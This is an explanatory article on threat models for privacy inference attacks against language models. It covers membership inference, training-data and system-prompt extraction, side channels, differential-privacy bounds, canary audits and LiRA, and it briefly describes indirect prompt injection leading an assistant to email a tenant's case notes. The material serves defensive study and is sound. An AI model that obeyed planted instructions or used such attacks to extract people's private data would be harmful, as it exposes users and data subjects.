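# Threat models for inference attacks on language models: attacker goals, required access and limits

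## What an inference attack is and what a threat model must state

An inference attack uses a machine-learning model's outputs, or related signals such as how long it takes to reply, to try to work out private information that the attacker hasn't been given. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns from a very large collection of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and writes by repeating that prediction. Private information can come from the training text, which may include people's records and posts, from users, who type in things they would tell few other people, and from the email, case files and databases that companies connect to these models. An attacker might want to know whether a certain patient's notes were in the training text, or what another customer asked this morning.

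How worrying an inference attack is depends on the attacker. A stranger with a free account and an engineer with a copy of the model can do very different things, and an attack that works for the engineer may be useless to the stranger. A threat model states which attacker is meant. Security engineers wrote threat models long before chatbots existed. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), which advises people who draft internet standards, describes a threat model as an account of the information, computing power and control of the system that an attacker can use. A threat model also has to rule out some threats because, as Rescorla and Korver write, "Nearly every security system is vulnerable to a sufficiently dedicated and resourceful attacker."

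### One question on its way through the system

In an invented case, a tenant tells a housing charity's chat assistant that her landlord has found out she is on parole and wants her gone by Friday. The charity rents the model behind the assistant from an AI company.

Suppose a woman uses her phone to message a charity's AI assistant over a café's wifi. Her message is encrypted, so the wifi's owner and her internet provider cannot read it, but they can see when packets travel, how large they are and where they go. The charity's server adds text that she never sees. This includes the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the assistant, and relevant passages that the software finds by searching the charity's files, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search should return her own earlier case notes, but a badly configured one can return someone else's.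 The server sends her message and the added text, together called the context, to the AI company, whose machines serve many customers at once and may reuse work between them. There the model uses its weights, the numbers set by training, to turn the context into a reply. If the assistant can also browse the web for her, the sites it visits receive some information too.

| Place | Private information there | Who can observe some of it |
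|---|---|---|
| Training data | Records, posts, past chats | The developer; indirectly, anyone who can query the model |
| Weights | Traces of the training data | The developer, or everybody if the weights are public |
| System prompt | Instructions, business rules, sometimes credentials | The charity and the AI company; users who coax it out |
| Retrieved documents and stored memories | Case notes, other people's files | The charity and the AI company; users; anyone able to plant text among the documents |
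| Serving hardware | Leftovers of other customers' requests | The AI company; other customers, through response times |
| Network | Size, timing and destination of encrypted packets | The wifi owner, the internet provider, others on the path |
| Websites that an agent visits | Which pages it requests, in what order and when | The site's owner |
| Stored logs | The full conversation | The AI company's staff, courts, intruders |

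Logs are the plainest risk in the table, but whoever opens them can read the text directly and has nothing to infer. They still matter here because logs can become training data. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed the privacy policies of the large providers and found that Anthropic, which makes Claude, changed its terms for consumer accounts in September 2025. Unless a user opted out, it would keep chats for five years instead of 30 days and train on them. Business customers kept their protections, so the change would not affect the tenant's message to the charity. If she had put the same question to a consumer chatbot, her message could have become training data, the risk in the table's first row.

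Researchers have studied some of these places much more than others. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 privacy papers published at leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 92% dealt with either the memorization of training data or the cryptographic protection of chats. Less than 8% dealt with everything else, including agents that leak their context and models that guess personal facts. A threat model for the first row can therefore draw on far more published work than one for most of the others. Mireshghallah and Li also claim that the most pressing harms lie in the less-studied areas, but this is a judgement that counting papers cannot establish.

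### Inference attacks and inference-time attacks

In machine learning, "inference" also means running a trained model, so an "inference-time attack" is any attack on a model in use, whatever its purpose. For example, tricking a chatbot into giving forbidden instructions is an inference-time attack, even though the attacker learns nothing private about anyone. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal: making the system unavailable, making it perform wrongly, compromising privacy, or getting around the owner's restrictions in order to misuse it.

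Inference attacks are one kind of privacy compromise. The category also includes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will later read. If a hidden instruction makes a charity's assistant email a tenant's case notes to a stranger, the notes have been stolen without any inference.

The line between inference and direct disclosure blurs when an attacker gets a model to print a secret in its reply. Language models also produce convincing false text, so the attacker still has to decide whether to believe the output. Vassilev and colleagues note that some models reveal email addresses at rates above 8% when asked, and that the replies may attach an address to the wrong person. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of how to extract system prompts, had no copy of the hidden prompt for comparison, so it counted an extraction as successful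 when repeated attempts agreed with each other and different techniques produced similar text. That is a sensible test, though a model can repeat the same false text.

### What the attacker wants to learn

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record or document was in a model's training data. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information. In the standard example, given in MIT's lecture notes *Data Privacy and Security*, every record in the training set belongs to a patient with HIV, so anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the set learns the neighbour's diagnosis. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) also applies the term to document stores, where the attacker tries to determine whether a retrieval system can fetch a given file. The difference matters to the defender because an operator can quickly delete a file from a store,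 whereas removing a record's influence from a trained model may mean training it again.

In training-data extraction, an attacker tries to recover the text a model was trained on, word for word or nearly so. In another of the MIT examples, a model trained on private code might reveal access keys that programmers had left in it. Some attackers try to recover any training text they can. Others start with part of a document and try to recover the rest. Vassilev and colleagues report that extraction works better when the attacker starts from more specific text.

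The literature uses "attribute inference" for two different attacks in which the attacker learns an undisclosed fact about a person. In the older sense, which the NIST taxonomy follows, the attacker knows part of someone's training record and uses the model to fill in a missing sensitive field. Makhlouf and colleagues use the term for an attack in which a model reads what a person has written and guesses their age, location or occupation. The first attack extracts information the model learned in training, while the second works with any capable model, even one whose training data contained nothing about the victim. Removing a person's record from the training data would therefore help against the first attack but do little against the second.

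Context extraction means getting a deployed system to reveal text placed in its input, such as the system prompt, retrieved documents or stored memories. The experiments in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) indicate that a model's ordinary answers carry statistical traces of secrets in its context, even when the answers never mention them. An attacker with a suitable decoder can use these traces to recover some information about the secrets. The researchers tested two kinds of secret, the values of digits and yes-or-no attributes, on a fixed set of models. They do not claim that an attacker could recover a whole case file this way.

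The remaining goal is to learn the topic or content of someone else's conversation. The attacker may never send the model a message and relies on a side channel, an unintended signal such as response time or packet size that reveals something about a secret. Rescorla and Korver call an attacker who only reads traffic "passive" and point out that the easiest way to become one is to join the victim's local network.

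Stealing the model is a separate goal because it gives the attacker the company's property, not a fact about a person. But an attacker who succeeds can then run the stronger attacks that require the weights.

### The six parts of a threat model

A threat model that others can check states the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and resources, the measure of success, and what is out of bounds. The last item marks the capability boundary, the line between what the attacker is assumed able and unable to do. *Just Ask* gives a short example. The attacker's goal is to recover the meaning of the system prompt with high fidelity. They can send any text through a standard chat interface and read the reply. They know that a language model is at the other end, but nothing about the prompt, the model's design or its defences. They can make multiple queries within practical limits on rate and cost. The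 measure of success is the agreement between attempts described above. The attacker cannot access weights or other internal states.

The phrase "practical limits" is vague about the attacker's resources, since it could mean fifty queries or fifty thousand. The MIT notes give a more exact example, in which the provider of an image-recognition service assumes that an attacker trying to steal its model cannot make more than 1,000 queries an hour or spend more than $100,000 on computing, beyond which this model would not be worth stealing. With figures like these, a reader can check whether a published attack stays within the limits. But a thousand queries an hour is 168,000 a week, so an hourly cap limits the total number of queries only if the threat model also states how long the attacker will wait and how many accounts they can open.

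Judging an attack by its cost against a single victim can also mislead. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* describes an attacker who must identify the target model and pay once to train a decoder against its public interface. The paper argues that the decoder then works on everyone who uses the model. An attack that would be far too expensive against one person may therefore be cheap per person against a million.

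Assumptions about what an attacker knows matter as much as assumptions about what an attacker can spend. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) describes Whiteout, a defence that a model's owner applies after a person asks that the model stop disclosing some private detail about them. The threat model has a basic attacker, who can only query the model and has not heard of Whiteout, and an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works, may hold or alter the weights, and may already know part of the answer. The adaptive attacker is the one that matters, because a defence that stops only attackers who don't know about it will fail once somebody describes it in public. Security engineers therefore follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a defence should survive an adversary who knows all about it.

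A threat model can legitimately exclude some attackers, but its exclusions deserve the closest reading. The Whiteout researchers explicitly leave for later work an attacker who knows who the victim's next-door neighbour is and asks the model for the neighbour's address. But a former partner or stalker is quite likely to know who the neighbours are, so this excludes some of the people a victim would most want to hide from. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), the attacker runs a website and plants a link or pop-up that draws a browsing agent to it. He uses the pages the agent requests, and their order and timing, to try to infer what the user asked. He cannot see traffic to other sites and has no access to an internet provider's systems, so a defence that defeats him offers no assurance against the provider.

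A system is secure under a threat model if no attacker who keeps within that model can defeat the security goal. Nobody can try every such attacker, so testing shows only that a defence withstands the attacks that were tried. Researchers can sometimes get a stronger guarantee by writing the goal and the measure of success as a privacy game, an experiment in which an adversary tries to guess a challenger's secret, and proving a limit on how often the adversary wins. Security teams work from catalogues of known attacks.

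### Black box, grey box, white box

Engineers usually summarise an attacker's access and knowledge as a colour. A black-box attacker can only query the model, while a white-box attacker has its weights. A grey-box attacker is in between, knowing something more than a user does, such as the model's architecture or which public model the developer started from. *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2023) lists an insider at the company and the public release of a model among the ways someone can get white-box access. Many developers now publish their models' weights, which gives every attacker white-box access to those models.

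Studies don't use these labels consistently. Smith and colleagues count an attacker as white-box if he knows even one component, such as the architecture or the distribution of the training data. That attacker would be grey-box in the NIST taxonomy. "Black-box" is the more misleading label. The black-box attacker in *Just Ask* sees only text. In *ReproMIA* (2026), a study of membership inference across several kinds of model, the attacker may see the numerical scores behind each prediction, or even the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted a given example. Two studies can both report a successful black-box attack, yet only one of them may apply to a chatbot that returns plain text.

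For this reason Vassilev and colleagues treat query access as a matter of degree. One scale is control over generation: a service may let its customers change the temperature, which makes the choice of the next token more or less random, or add a logit bias, which raises or lowers the chance of particular tokens. The other is the richness of what comes back, from a single reply to several alternatives or the log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token. Log-probabilities matter a good deal for membership inference. If the service will score a text that the attacker supplies, he can compute its perplexity,

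exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ),

where n is the number of tokens and each term is the log-probability of one token given those before it. Low perplexity means the model rated the text as likely, a hint that the text was in the training data. It is only a hint, since stock phrases score low everywhere, and attackers therefore often compare the result with that of a reference model, a similar model trained without the record. Take the scores away and the attacker loses this calculation. Smith and colleagues describe an attack on machine-translation systems that failed when the attacker could see only the translated text. That is one early result on an older sort of system, and it does not show that plain text is safe.

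Alongside these levels, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four capabilities of an attacker on generative AI:

- Training data control: the attacker inserts or alters some of the text from which the model learns.
- Query access: the attacker sends inputs to the model and reads what comes back.
- Resource control: the attacker alters documents or web pages that the model will read while answering someone else.
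- Model control: the attacker changes the model's parameters, through published weights or through a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a company's model further on their own data.

A threat model should state which of these four capabilities the attacker has, because having one does not imply having another. The website owner in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* has resource control and needs no query access. An ordinary customer of the housing charity has only query access. The café owner watching packets has none of the four, because they all concern what goes into the model or its training and he puts nothing in. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity, so a threat model that used only their list would omit him. Rescorla and Korver's passive attacker covers his case.

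### The same attack with one assumption changed

As an invented example, suppose that a membership inference attack on the model trained on HIV patients' records flags 80% of the people in the training set and wrongly flags 5% of people outside it. An insurer has the records the attack needs for 200 people, 100 of whom were in the training set. The attack flags 80 people correctly and 5 wrongly, so its precision, the share of flagged people who were in the training set, is 94%. The insurer has in effect learned the diagnoses of 80 people.

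If the insurer runs the same attack on the same model for a town of 100,000 that contains the same 100 patients, it again flags 80 of them. But it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,900 residents, or 4,995 people, so precision falls to 1.6%. The drop comes entirely from the lower base rate, meaning the proportion of members among the people the attacker examines. The attack is now almost useless for learning anyone's diagnosis, but it would still harm the 4,995 people if the insurer raised their premiums anyway.

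## What formal definitions and proofs can bound

The insurer's attack had known hit and false alarm rates. Nobody has such figures for attacks that don't exist yet, so a defender would like a limit that holds for every attacker of a given kind. To prove one, researchers have to say exactly what the attacker receives and what counts as success. They do this with privacy games, a method borrowed from cryptography. In *SoK*, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) collected published games for attacks on training data. For membership inference alone, they found variants whose small differences could substantially alter the results.

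### The membership game, line by line

Their running example has five steps. Here the records are patients' notes.

1. The challenger draws n notes at random from a large population. These are the training set.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin and keeps the result secret.
3. On heads, the challenger picks one note at random from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh note from the population. Either way, this note is the challenge record.
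4. The challenger trains a model on the training set.
5. The adversary receives the model, the challenge record, the training algorithm, the number n and the distribution from which the notes came, and guesses how the coin landed.

Each part of a threat model corresponds to something in these steps. The attacker's goal is the guess in step 5. If he has to fill in a missing field of the note instead, the game is about attribute inference in the older sense. The attacker's knowledge is whatever else he receives in step 5. Without the distribution, for instance, he couldn't draw similar notes and train reference models on them. An attacker with what Vassilev and colleagues call training data control can also add his own records to the training set before step 4.

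Access depends on how the adversary receives the model. In step 5 he gets the model itself, weights included, so the game as written has a white-box attacker. For a black-box attacker, the challenger keeps the model and answers queries through an oracle, a procedure that the adversary can call but cannot look inside. Salem and colleagues give one with a limit of N queries:

count = count + 1; if count ≤ N, return the model's top-scoring answer; otherwise return nothing.

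This line limits the attacker's resources and lets him see only the top answer, without log-probabilities. To model the hourly cap in the MIT example, the game would also need a clock. The game excludes any information the challenger doesn't give the attacker. The oracle returns an answer but not the time it took, so a proof about this game doesn't apply to the café owner who watches packets.

Details that look harmless can let an adversary win without using the model. In step 3, the fresh note might by chance already be in the training set, and some researchers avoid this by drawing non-members only from outside it. But suppose half of all draws from the population are the same form letter. The letter is then almost certainly in the training set and can almost never appear as a non-member. An adversary who answers "member" for the letter and "non-member" for anything else is right about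 75% of the time without the model. Salem and colleagues treat this choice as minor in most settings, but the example shows why a success rate needs a baseline.

### Whose privacy the game measures

In step 3 the challenger picks the record at random, so the result describes the average patient. An attack that does no better than random guessing on average may still work reliably on someone whose notes describe a rare disease, because the model has few similar notes to learn from.

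To measure one person's risk, researchers can fix that person's record as the challenge record in advance and redraw everything else. They can also let the adversary choose the record. A bound that holds in this version holds for everyone, including outliers, because the adversary can choose the most exposed record. In both versions, some part of the game must remain random, because "every possible adversary" includes one with the right answer hard-coded.

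*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar division but also varies whether the model is fixed. A company releasing a particular model wants to know what that model leaks, whereas somebody comparing training methods wants an average over many models. In the strictest game, both the record and the rest of the training set are fixed, and only the randomness of training varies. Ye and colleagues argue that similar-looking attacks can measure different kinds of leakage in these games, so their success rates are not comparable. The choice of record alone can greatly affect the result. Their strongest attack reached an AUC of 0.984 on the records most vulnerable to it.

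### Measures of success

The plainest measure is how often the adversary guesses correctly, but its meaning depends on how often he would be right without the model. If 95% of the patients in a hospital are over 60, anyone can "infer" a patient's age group with 95% accuracy. Cryptographers therefore use advantage, which rescales the success rate P against the baseline G:

advantage = (P − G) / (1 − G).

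Advantage is 0 for an adversary who gains nothing from the model and 1 for one who is always right. When a fair coin decides membership, the probability G of guessing correctly without the model is one half, and advantage becomes 2P − 1, where P is the probability of guessing correctly with the model. This equals the true-positive rate (the share of members that the attack flags) minus the false-positive rate (the share of non-members that it flags by mistake).

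Advantage is easy to interpret, and Salem and colleagues prefer it partly because it connects neatly to proofs. But two attacks with the same advantage can differ greatly in how often their accusations are correct. Suppose one attack flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members, while another flags 54.5% of members and 45.5% of non-members. Both have an advantage of 0.09. If half the candidates are members, 91% of the first attack's accusations are correct, against 54.5% of the second's. The first attack misses most members, but an attacker can usually trust its accusations. Many researchers therefore now report the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate. AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, has a similar weakness to advantage because it averages over every possible threshold, including ones with too many false alarms to be useful.

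Precision depends on the base rate r as well as on the true-positive and false-positive rates:

precision = (r × TPR) / (r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR stand for those two rates. The 91% for the first attack assumed that half the candidates were members. If one in a thousand is a member, 10,000 candidates include only 10. The attack flags one of them along with about 100 non-members, and precision is about 1%.

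A flag multiplies the odds that a candidate is a member by TPR / FPR, which is 10 for this attack. If one candidate in a thousand is a member, an attacker needs a ratio of 999 for half of the flagged candidates to be members.

### Which protections carry over

Salem and colleagues worked out, for five attacker goals, when testing a model against membership inference also covers the other attacks. One goal is property inference, where the attacker wants a fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of patients with HIV. Another is differential-privacy distinguishing, where the attacker chooses the entire training set except for one record, names two candidates for that record, and has to tell which one the challenger used.

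Researchers can prove that protection against one attack also protects against another by showing that anyone who could carry out the second could use it to carry out the first. Suppose an attacker can fill in missing fields in the records of people in the training set. He can then test whether a complete record was in the set by hiding a field he already knows and checking whether his method recovers it. A model that resists membership inference must therefore resist attribute inference to the same degree.

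Conversely, a bound on how well attackers can infer a missing field also bounds membership inference, but less tightly. An attacker with a membership test and a record missing one field can guess the field at random and test whether the completed record was a member. If the field has m possible values, the attacker's advantage is 1/m of the membership test's. That is half for a yes-or-no field but one ten-thousandth for a four-digit PIN, so a proof that attackers can't guess PINs would bound membership inference only very weakly.

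| A model that resists | also resists | but may still fail against |
|---|---|---|
| Differential-privacy distinguishing | Membership and attribute inference; reconstruction, under extra conditions | Property inference |
| Membership inference | Attribute inference, equally well | Reconstruction, distinguishing, property inference |
| Attribute inference | Membership inference, with a limit m times weaker | Reconstruction, distinguishing, property inference |
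| Reconstruction of a record by someone who knows all the others | Membership and attribute inference, with a limit weaker by the number of possible records | Distinguishing, property inference |
| Property inference | None of the others | All of the others |

The reconstruction row looks more reassuring than it is, because the limit that carries over is nearly useless for any text longer than a few words. The number of possible records is enormous at that length.

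More surprisingly, a limit on membership inference does not guarantee a limit on reconstruction, even though recovering a whole record sounds harder than recognising one. Salem and colleagues prove this with a toy model that is just the total of its training records, each of them 0 or 1 with equal chance. One record hardly moves the total, so the membership advantage is at most 1/√n for n records, or 1% for 10,000. But somebody who already knows 9,999 of the records can subtract them from the total to get the last one. When Salem and colleagues gave the membership attacker the same knowledge as the reconstruction attacker, a version of the protection did carry over.

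The same toy example shows that the guarantee cannot cover property inference, because dividing the total by n gives an excellent estimate of the proportion of ones.

### The limit that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy is a guarantee about a training procedure. In the standard definition, which Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, restate, a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outcomes,

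Pr[M(S) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) is in O] + δ.

Epsilon controls how much one record can change the odds, and delta is a tiny allowance for failure. To turn this into a limit on membership inference, let S contain the record and S′ lack it, and let O be all the models that would lead the attacker to answer "member". The left side is then his true-positive rate and the probability on the right is his false-positive rate, so

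TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

This step holds however the attacker reaches his answer, even if he has the weights, knows every other record and has unlimited computing power. The limit therefore also covers a weaker attacker who can only chat with the model.

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.39, so an attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most about 7.4% of members, ignoring δ. If one candidate in a thousand is a member, fewer than 1% of the records this attacker flags will be members. The same guarantee looks much weaker when expressed as advantage. Salem and colleagues give the tightest known bound, (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1), which is 0.76 for ε = 2. This allows an adversary in the coin-flip game to be right up to 88% of the time.

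With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so at a 1% false-positive rate the formula gives an upper bound of 2,981% on the true-positive rate, which rules nothing out. Exchanging the roles of S and S′ gives a second inequality, which lowers the bound to 99.97%. The guarantee still restricts an attacker who tolerates only one false positive per 100,000 non-members, since he can identify at most about 3% of members. A developer who describes a model as "differentially private" without giving epsilon has therefore told the public very little.

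These limits are upper bounds. The best practical attack may fall far below them, and the definition alone is not enough to determine whether it does.

### Checking the proof with canaries

Auditors approach the same quantity from below. They attack the training procedure and calculate the smallest epsilon consistent with their success. Rearranging the inequality gives

ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR ).

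To measure the two rates, auditors need records whose membership they control, so they plant canaries, which are artificial records that nobody would otherwise write. In an example from Salem and colleagues, the challenger inserts "the PIN is" followed by four random digits into the training data several times. Because the challenger knows how the digits were drawn, he can measure how much easier the trained model makes them to guess. For an audit of differential privacy, Ye and colleagues point to their strictest game, in which a fixed record, preferably an awkward one, is either added to a fixed dataset or left out.

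In an invented example, an auditor trains 1,000 small models with a canary and 1,000 without it. The attack flags 300 of the first group and 10 of the second, so the rates are 30% and 1%, and the natural log of their ratio is about 3.4. Some of that difference could be luck, and using the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval for each rate lowers the figure to about 2.7. If the developer claimed ε = 2, there is a mistake in the proof or, more likely, in the code. If the developer claimed ε = 8, the audit is consistent with the claim, and the true value is probably between 2.7 and 8.

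A low audit result is much harder to interpret, because the procedure may leak little or the auditor may have chosen a weak canary or a weak attack. Repeating the training to compare results is also expensive, and few organisations can train a large language model even twice. An auditor can instead plant many canaries in one model's training data and leave out an equal number, but these are not independent trials because they share a training run.

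### A language model trained this way

Until recently, developers mostly applied differential privacy to small models or to fine-tuning. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter Google model trained with differential privacy from the start, and calls it the largest open-weight model of its kind. Anybody can download the weights, so an attacker has the white-box access that the guarantee assumes.

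The method modifies ordinary training. At each step, the software works out how each training example would change the weights, shrinks any change that exceeds a set size, adds the changes together and then adds random noise, so no single example can stand out much from the noise. Large batches help because the useful signal grows with the batch while the noise does not. Sinha and colleagues used an average of about 518,000 examples per step over 100,000 steps, and limited each example to 1,024 tokens to make batches this large feasible.

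The result is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The unit of protection matters as much as these values because a sequence may hold several short documents or part of a long one. The sampling process could also include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit.

If a document appears in two sequences, removing it takes two steps under the definition. Each step can multiply the odds by e², so the effective epsilon is 4. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attacker's maximum true-positive rate rises from 7.4% to about 55%. With three copies, this limit disappears. Someone whose home address is on a hundred web pages gets no meaningful protection from this guarantee, though she may still benefit from Google's attempt to filter out certain personal information before training.

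Epsilon also depends on which datasets the developer compares. For VaultGemma, Sinha and colleagues compared training on a sequence with training on a blank in its place. In Salem and colleagues' distinguishing game, the challenger swaps one record for another. This amounts to two changes, blanking the old record and then filling in the new one, so VaultGemma's epsilon for that game could be as high as 4. Two models with the same advertised epsilon may therefore have different guarantees.

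This lowered the model's quality. The table compares its scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
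| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now yields models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Their privately trained model, VaultGemma, scores below even GPT-2 on HellaSwag. It trails Gemma 3 most on trivia, as one might expect, because limiting each document's influence makes it hard for a model to learn facts that appear in only a few documents. But privacy doesn't account for the whole gap, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 recipe and training data and so also lacks Gemma 3's other improvements.

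Sinha and colleagues prompted VaultGemma with the openings of about a million training samples and detected no memorized continuations, but they did detect some from every ordinary Gemma model.

### What falls outside the proof

VaultGemma's guarantee covers the text it was trained on, not anything a user types later. If a housing charity ran its assistant on VaultGemma, a tenant's message about her parole would arrive as context, and the model could repeat it to anyone who gained access to that context. The charity's own fine-tuning data would have no guarantee either, unless the charity also used differential privacy for that step. Developers commonly do the reverse, fine-tuning an ordinary model with differential privacy and calling the result private, even though the far larger body of text from the original training has no protection. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can create a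 false sense of security.

Differential privacy also permits a model to reveal facts about groups. Salem and colleagues prove this by adding noise to the total in the toy example. The noise needed to hide one record stays the same size as the dataset grows, so the estimate of the overall proportion becomes more accurate. They cite an earlier experiment in which a differentially private classifier of network traffic revealed that its training data included visits to Google. A hospital might want to keep the share of its patients with HIV confidential, and it would need another way to do so.

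Property inference can also be mistaken for membership inference. Suppose all the training notes come from one clinic and the researchers take their non-members from another. An attacker who can tell which clinic's style the model has learned will identify members very well without recognising any individual note. Salem and colleagues prove that the attacker's advantage in this situation is at most the sum of the best membership advantage and the best property-inference advantage. Differential privacy limits only the first term. Readers of an impressive membership result should therefore check where the non-members came from, since the choice of non-members has been a recurring problem in experiments on language models.

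Salem and colleagues note that most published games set no limit on the attacker's queries, memory or computing power. A proof against such an attacker is stronger than one against a realistic attacker, but achieving it lowers the model's quality. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani argue that a company that never releases its weights accepts this loss to guard against an attacker who doesn't exist, and they propose protecting the model's answers instead. Their method starts from a public model and trains 128 small add-ons on overlapping halves of the private data, so that each record is in exactly half of them. One add-on is picked at random as the real one, and its identity is kept secret. The add-ons vote on each token. When they all agree, the vote reveals nothing about which one is real. When they disagree, the system adds noise in proportion to the disagreement.

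The total information leaked about the secret is at most b × T, where b is the budget for each token and T is the number of tokens. With b = 2⁻³² and a million tokens, this is about 0.00023, and the attacker's chance of guessing membership rises from 50% to at most about 50% + √(0.00023 / 2), or 51.08%. The model, a small GPT-2, kept at least 74% of the benefit of fine-tuning. A provider can use this bound to set a query limit by calculating in advance how many tokens a budget allows. The guarantee is weaker than differential privacy in one respect, because it assumes that the real add-on saw a randomly chosen half of the records, whereas differential privacy holds for any dataset, including one that an attacker arranged.

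### Membership and extraction need separate limits

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani then forced some of the add-ons to memorize a canary. The system printed the canary at essentially the same rate whether or not the real add-on had memorized it. A membership attacker therefore could not tell from the answers whether the real add-on had seen the canary, as the proof guarantees, but an attacker who wanted the secret itself could still get it.

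Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, argue that this is a general problem. Membership inference and differential privacy both concern how much better an attacker does with the model than without it. An attacker who wants text only needs the text to come out. They cite a bound on the chance p₁ of recovering a record from a differentially private model, given the chance p₀ of producing it without the model:

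p₁ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ.

For a random six-digit code, p₀ is one in a million, and with ε = 2 the model raises it to at most about 7.4 in a million. For a passage that any decent language model would complete correctly half the time, the bound is 88%. Differential privacy therefore works well for a hard-to-guess secret that appears once in the training data, but it offers little to the owner of a famous copyrighted book.

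Liu and colleagues claim to prove that protection against extraction and protection against distinguishing do not imply each other. Their proofs are not decisive, because they compare upper bounds on the two risks, and a higher upper bound does not show that any model reaches it. Two simple examples establish the point better. A program that prints the same sentence whatever its training data is perfectly private, with ε = 0, but if that sentence happens to be in the protected text, an attacker gets it on the first try. A service that truthfully answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a record was in the training set reveals membership completely but never prints a passage.

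It is debatable whether the first example is a privacy failure, since the model would have produced the sentence even if the record had never existed. But Liu and colleagues are also concerned with copyright, and this objection matters little to a publisher.

(l, b)-inextractability measures extraction by the number of queries it takes. A service is (l, b)-inextractable if an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to make it print any protected run of l tokens. To estimate b, researchers feed the model each protected text and record the rank of each correct next token among its predictions. An attacker who could adjust the sampling settings perfectly would get a token of rank r with probability of at most 1/r. If the model ranks 45 tokens of a 50-token passage first and the other five second, this attacker's chance of extracting the passage is 1/2⁵, so the attack takes about 32 attempts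 and b is 5. If the attacker would accept any one of a million passages, b falls by up to 20.

The two risks did diverge in their tests. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on a company's emails with differential privacy reduced extraction, but lowering epsilon further did not reduce it by several orders of magnitude, especially for ten-token sequences.

Their measure deliberately overestimates what an attacker can do through sampling, because it assumes he knows the rank of each token before seeing it, which no real attacker does. However, it also assumes that the text preceding a passage is the best prompt for extracting it. That held in all of their experiments, but they have not proved it, and a better prompt could make b smaller than the estimate. The provider also has to supply the list of protected texts, so the measure cannot cover a sensitive passage that nobody realised was in the training data.

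## Controlled experiments on membership inference

An upper bound on attack success doesn't show how well real attacks work. Researchers measure this by attacking models whose training data they know and counting how often the attack correctly guesses whether a document was in that data. The attacker in these experiments already has the document.

### How the attacks score a document

The simplest attack uses the document's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so the attacker picks a threshold and calls every document with a loss below it a member. But predictable text has a low loss whether or not the developer trained on it.

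Some attacks try to correct for this using the target model alone. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested several in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* One divides the loss by the document's size after compression with zlib, a file-compression program, since repetitive text is easy both to predict and to compress. Min-K% averages the loss over only the least likely tokens, where training on the document should make the most difference. Another attack swaps a few words and checks how much the loss changes.

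An attacker can correct for a document's predictability more directly with a reference model, by subtracting the document's average log-probability under the reference from its average under the target. If the averages are −2.13 under the reference and −2.10 under the target, the score is 0.03, and most of the effect of predictability cancels out. A suitable reference is hard to find because developers collect much of the same web, so the reference may have been trained on the document too. Duan and colleagues tried several public models as references and found that most worked poorly, as did all of them combined.

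The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, uses many reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained 128 for each attack, each on a random half of a large pool of documents. About 64 of the models therefore trained on any given document and about 64 did not. The attacker records the document's loss under every model and calculates which group the target's loss fits better:

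Λ = (density of the target's loss among models trained with the document) / (density among models trained without it).

In an invented example, a letter's loss averages 2.00 in the first group and 2.10 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each, and the target's loss is 2.00. If the losses follow a bell curve, Λ is e^0.5, or about 1.65, which is weak evidence. If the model had memorized the letter and the gap between the averages were 0.30, a target loss equal to the first group's average would give a Λ of e^4.5, or about 90. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* that LiRA's offline version ranks documents exactly as the simple subtraction does when it has only one reference model and assumes the same spread for every document.

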